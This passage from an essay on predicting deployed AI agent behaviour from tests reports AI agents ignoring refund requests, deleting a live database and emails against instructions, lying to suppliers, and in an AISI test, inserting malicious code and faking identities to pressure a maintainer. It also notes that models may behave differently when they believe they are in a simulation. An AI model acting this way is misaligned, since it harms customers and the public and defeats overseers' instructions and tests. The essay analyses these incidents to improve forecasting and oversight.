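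Andon Labs has since added some of what it learned to the simulation. The additions include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. This makes the test more like a real business, but an agent may treat a simulated customer differently from a real one. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, described another Claude model, Fable, considering whether to withhold a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed.

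The agents in the real shops made the opposite mistake and gave customers too much. Those were older models, so Opus 5 might be as stingy with real customers as it was with simulated ones. The simulation can't show whether it would be, because a model that refuses refunds only to customers it believes are fictional would get the same score as one that refuses them to everyone.

### The same agent with real and simulated customers

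The shops changed the model, the customers and the tools all at once, while two experiments with τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, changed only the customers. In both experiments, people took the place of the language model that normally plays the customer. They read the same instructions as the model and chatted with the same agent.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 airline and shop tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. A forecast of 77.8% would overstate successes by a factor of 1.2, but it would understate failures, which a shop has to plan for, by a factor of 1.6 (22%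 against an actual 36%).

The simulated customers were easier to serve because they behaved unlike people. They tended to give all their details at once and to cooperate when the agent made a mistake. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. A message like "ok how long does that take?" was more typical of people.

However, a simulated customer can talk unnaturally and still give a useful forecast. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people. Making a simulator more lifelike may not improve its forecasts. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people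 they had observed. Some of its habits became more like those of the people, but the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

In the other experiment, *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always completed, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With people in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the overall forecast looks good.

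The total looks good partly because large errors cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39% of the time. Some of this is probably chance, since an agent will often do a little better on its next attempt at tasks picked because it had failed them five times in a row. But a shop that relied on the total would be wrong about which requests its agent could handle.

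The forecast was also more accurate for some customers than for others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the older Black group had only 22 people. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were small enough to be due to chance. Testing with a single simulated customer does not reveal the dialect gap, and a shop whose customers differ from the people in a test could see a different failure rate even if both groups make the same requests.

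Participants in both studies were playing the role of customers, with no money at stake and no faulty product at home. The benchmark's grading is another weakness. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. Of the conversations the benchmark had marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% to be successes, and they judged 33% of those it had passed to be failures or only partial successes. Participants couldn't see the database, so they may have missed some errors, but predicting the benchmark's score is clearly different from predicting whether customers will be satisfied.

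### How long agents work alone

In tests, an agent usually works by itself, but a person using a coding agent can approve each action, interrupt or take over. How often people do this affects how many of the agent's mistakes reach a real system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they do so with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

In Anthropic's data, half of the agent's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, measured from when it started working to when it stopped. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure is based on how long a person would need rather than how long the agent ran, but most real use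 was still much less demanding than the tasks at the limit of what the model could do.

The longest turns lengthened steadily, without a jump when new models came out, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed. The rise partly reversed after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because new users doubled the user base by mid-February and people returned to more routine work after the holidays. A forecast that extended the autumn trend would have been wrong within weeks, even with no change in what the model could do.

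People also supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for problems instead of checking each step.

The same agent can do more or less damage depending on how closely users supervise it, so a forecast needs to account for supervision. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful command in 100 of every 100,000 turns. Users stop 90% of these commands when they have to approve each action, and 30% when they don't. If 20% of turns run without approval, 22 harmful commands get through. If that share rises to 40%, 34 get through, about 1.5 times as many, although a test of the agent would show no change.

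People don't always interrupt an agent because it made a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic can't say whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

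Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 0.8% rate is reassuring for a single call, but the share of runs that include an irreversible action depends on how those actions are distributed. If they were spread randomly across calls, about 55% of runs with 100 calls would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in a few agents that send many emails, nearly all other runs would contain none. Anthropic can't tell which is closer because it has no reliable way to link these calls into runs. It also can't tell which calls came from other people's tests.

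A forecast needs to estimate which situations an agent will meet and how often it will misbehave in each one. Usage data of this kind are good evidence about the first but contain much less information about the second.

### Two incidents

In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, a case that Rabanser and colleagues cite. SWE-bench, the best-known coding test of the time, covered some of the skills the assistant needed, but it would not have revealed this risk because it contains no live customer data and no instruction to leave such data alone. A relevant test would have put the agent in charge of a copy of a working database, told it to change nothing, and then given it a problem that seemed to call for a change.

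The other incident happened in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In the most serious case described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it considered several cases close calls.

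AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. The 10 runs were 9 of the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). AISI found no unauthorised actions in the 44 runs by five other models.

These shares are a poor guide to behaviour outside that week's test. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used public messages in which an earlier agent offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. That may have pushed it towards breaking the rules, although agents also broke them in runs where they had what they needed. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

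AISI had allowed internet access in tests of earlier models and judged the risk acceptable. It had no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour, and it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. The first sign of trouble was a general security alert about data leaving the system. AISI is now searching its past tests for similar cases it may have missed, so the earlier absence of reports was weaker evidence than it seemed.

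Tests for scheming might not have helped either, because these agents were pursuing the goal AISI had set. A closer precedent was the simulated vending business, where Petersson reports that agents lied to suppliers about rival offers to make more money, though no one had asked them to deceive. A forecaster could have taken this as a sign that a hard goal and access to strangers might lead to deception, but could not have used it to estimate how far an agent would go in deceiving people or how often it would do so.

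### What incident reports leave out

The AISI case is unusual because the institute also published the number of runs in which the behavior did not occur. Most reports describe only the failure. Milli Chronicle (2026), for example, describes incidents from ordinary use, including one in which an agent deleted and archived large numbers of emails against explicit instructions. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this incident without knowing how many times similar agents handled email without a problem.

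The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of runs × rate of failure × share of failures reported.

Suppose one agent has ten reported failures in a million runs and another has two in 10,000. If people report the same share of each agent's failures, the second agent fails 20 times as often, although the first looks worse in the news. If the number of reports triples in a year, the agents may have become less reliable, or people may be using them three times as much.

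The share of failures that get reported varies even more, because people notice and publish the striking ones. Suppose half of all deleted databases become public, but only one in 10,000 false refund reports does. Five public cases of each would then mean 10 deleted databases and 50,000 false refund reports. A shop that planned its tests by counting news stories would spend too much time on deleted databases, unless each one would cost it thousands of times as much as a false refund report.

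Project Vend illustrates how incident records can give a partial picture of agents' behaviour. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the project as a case in which users manipulated agents into giving away stock and losing more than $1,000 (*AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, OECD, 2025). The entry has the same date as Anthropic's report that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Both accounts can be accurate, because an incident monitor does not record uneventful weeks.

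An absence of reports can mislead in the same way. Petersson's company also runs a café in Stockholm, where it asked its GPT agent to justify the opening hours. The agent concluded from past sales that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. A developer makes the same mistake by concluding that an agent never misuses a tool when nobody has checked for misuse.

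One incident is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, and it gives testers a situation to recreate. Andon Labs recreated one such situation after a radio station run by a Gemini agent played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. Petersson points out that nobody can run thousands of identical radio stations to see how often this would happen, so the company copied the station's real history up to the request and let different models continue from there in simulation. OpenAI similarly replays old conversations.

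In 25 trials each, Grok 4.3 played the song over 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. In some of Gemini's trials, its reasoning mentioned the song's associations and the need for care, but the agent still played it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though with 25 trials this only rules out rates above about 11% with 95% confidence. Starting from real history seemed to make the models less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

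These trials estimate how often a model complies with one particular request, but the station needs its logs to find out how often listeners make such requests. The shop could combine trials and logs in the same way. If a customer complains about a false refund report, the shop's engineers could restore that conversation to the moment the payment service stopped responding and run the agent 100 times from there. If the agent gives a false report in 8 runs, and the logs show that the service hangs in 1% of refund conversations, the shop can expect about 80 false reports in 100,000 refund conversations. This estimate assumes that other hung payments resemble the one in the complaint.
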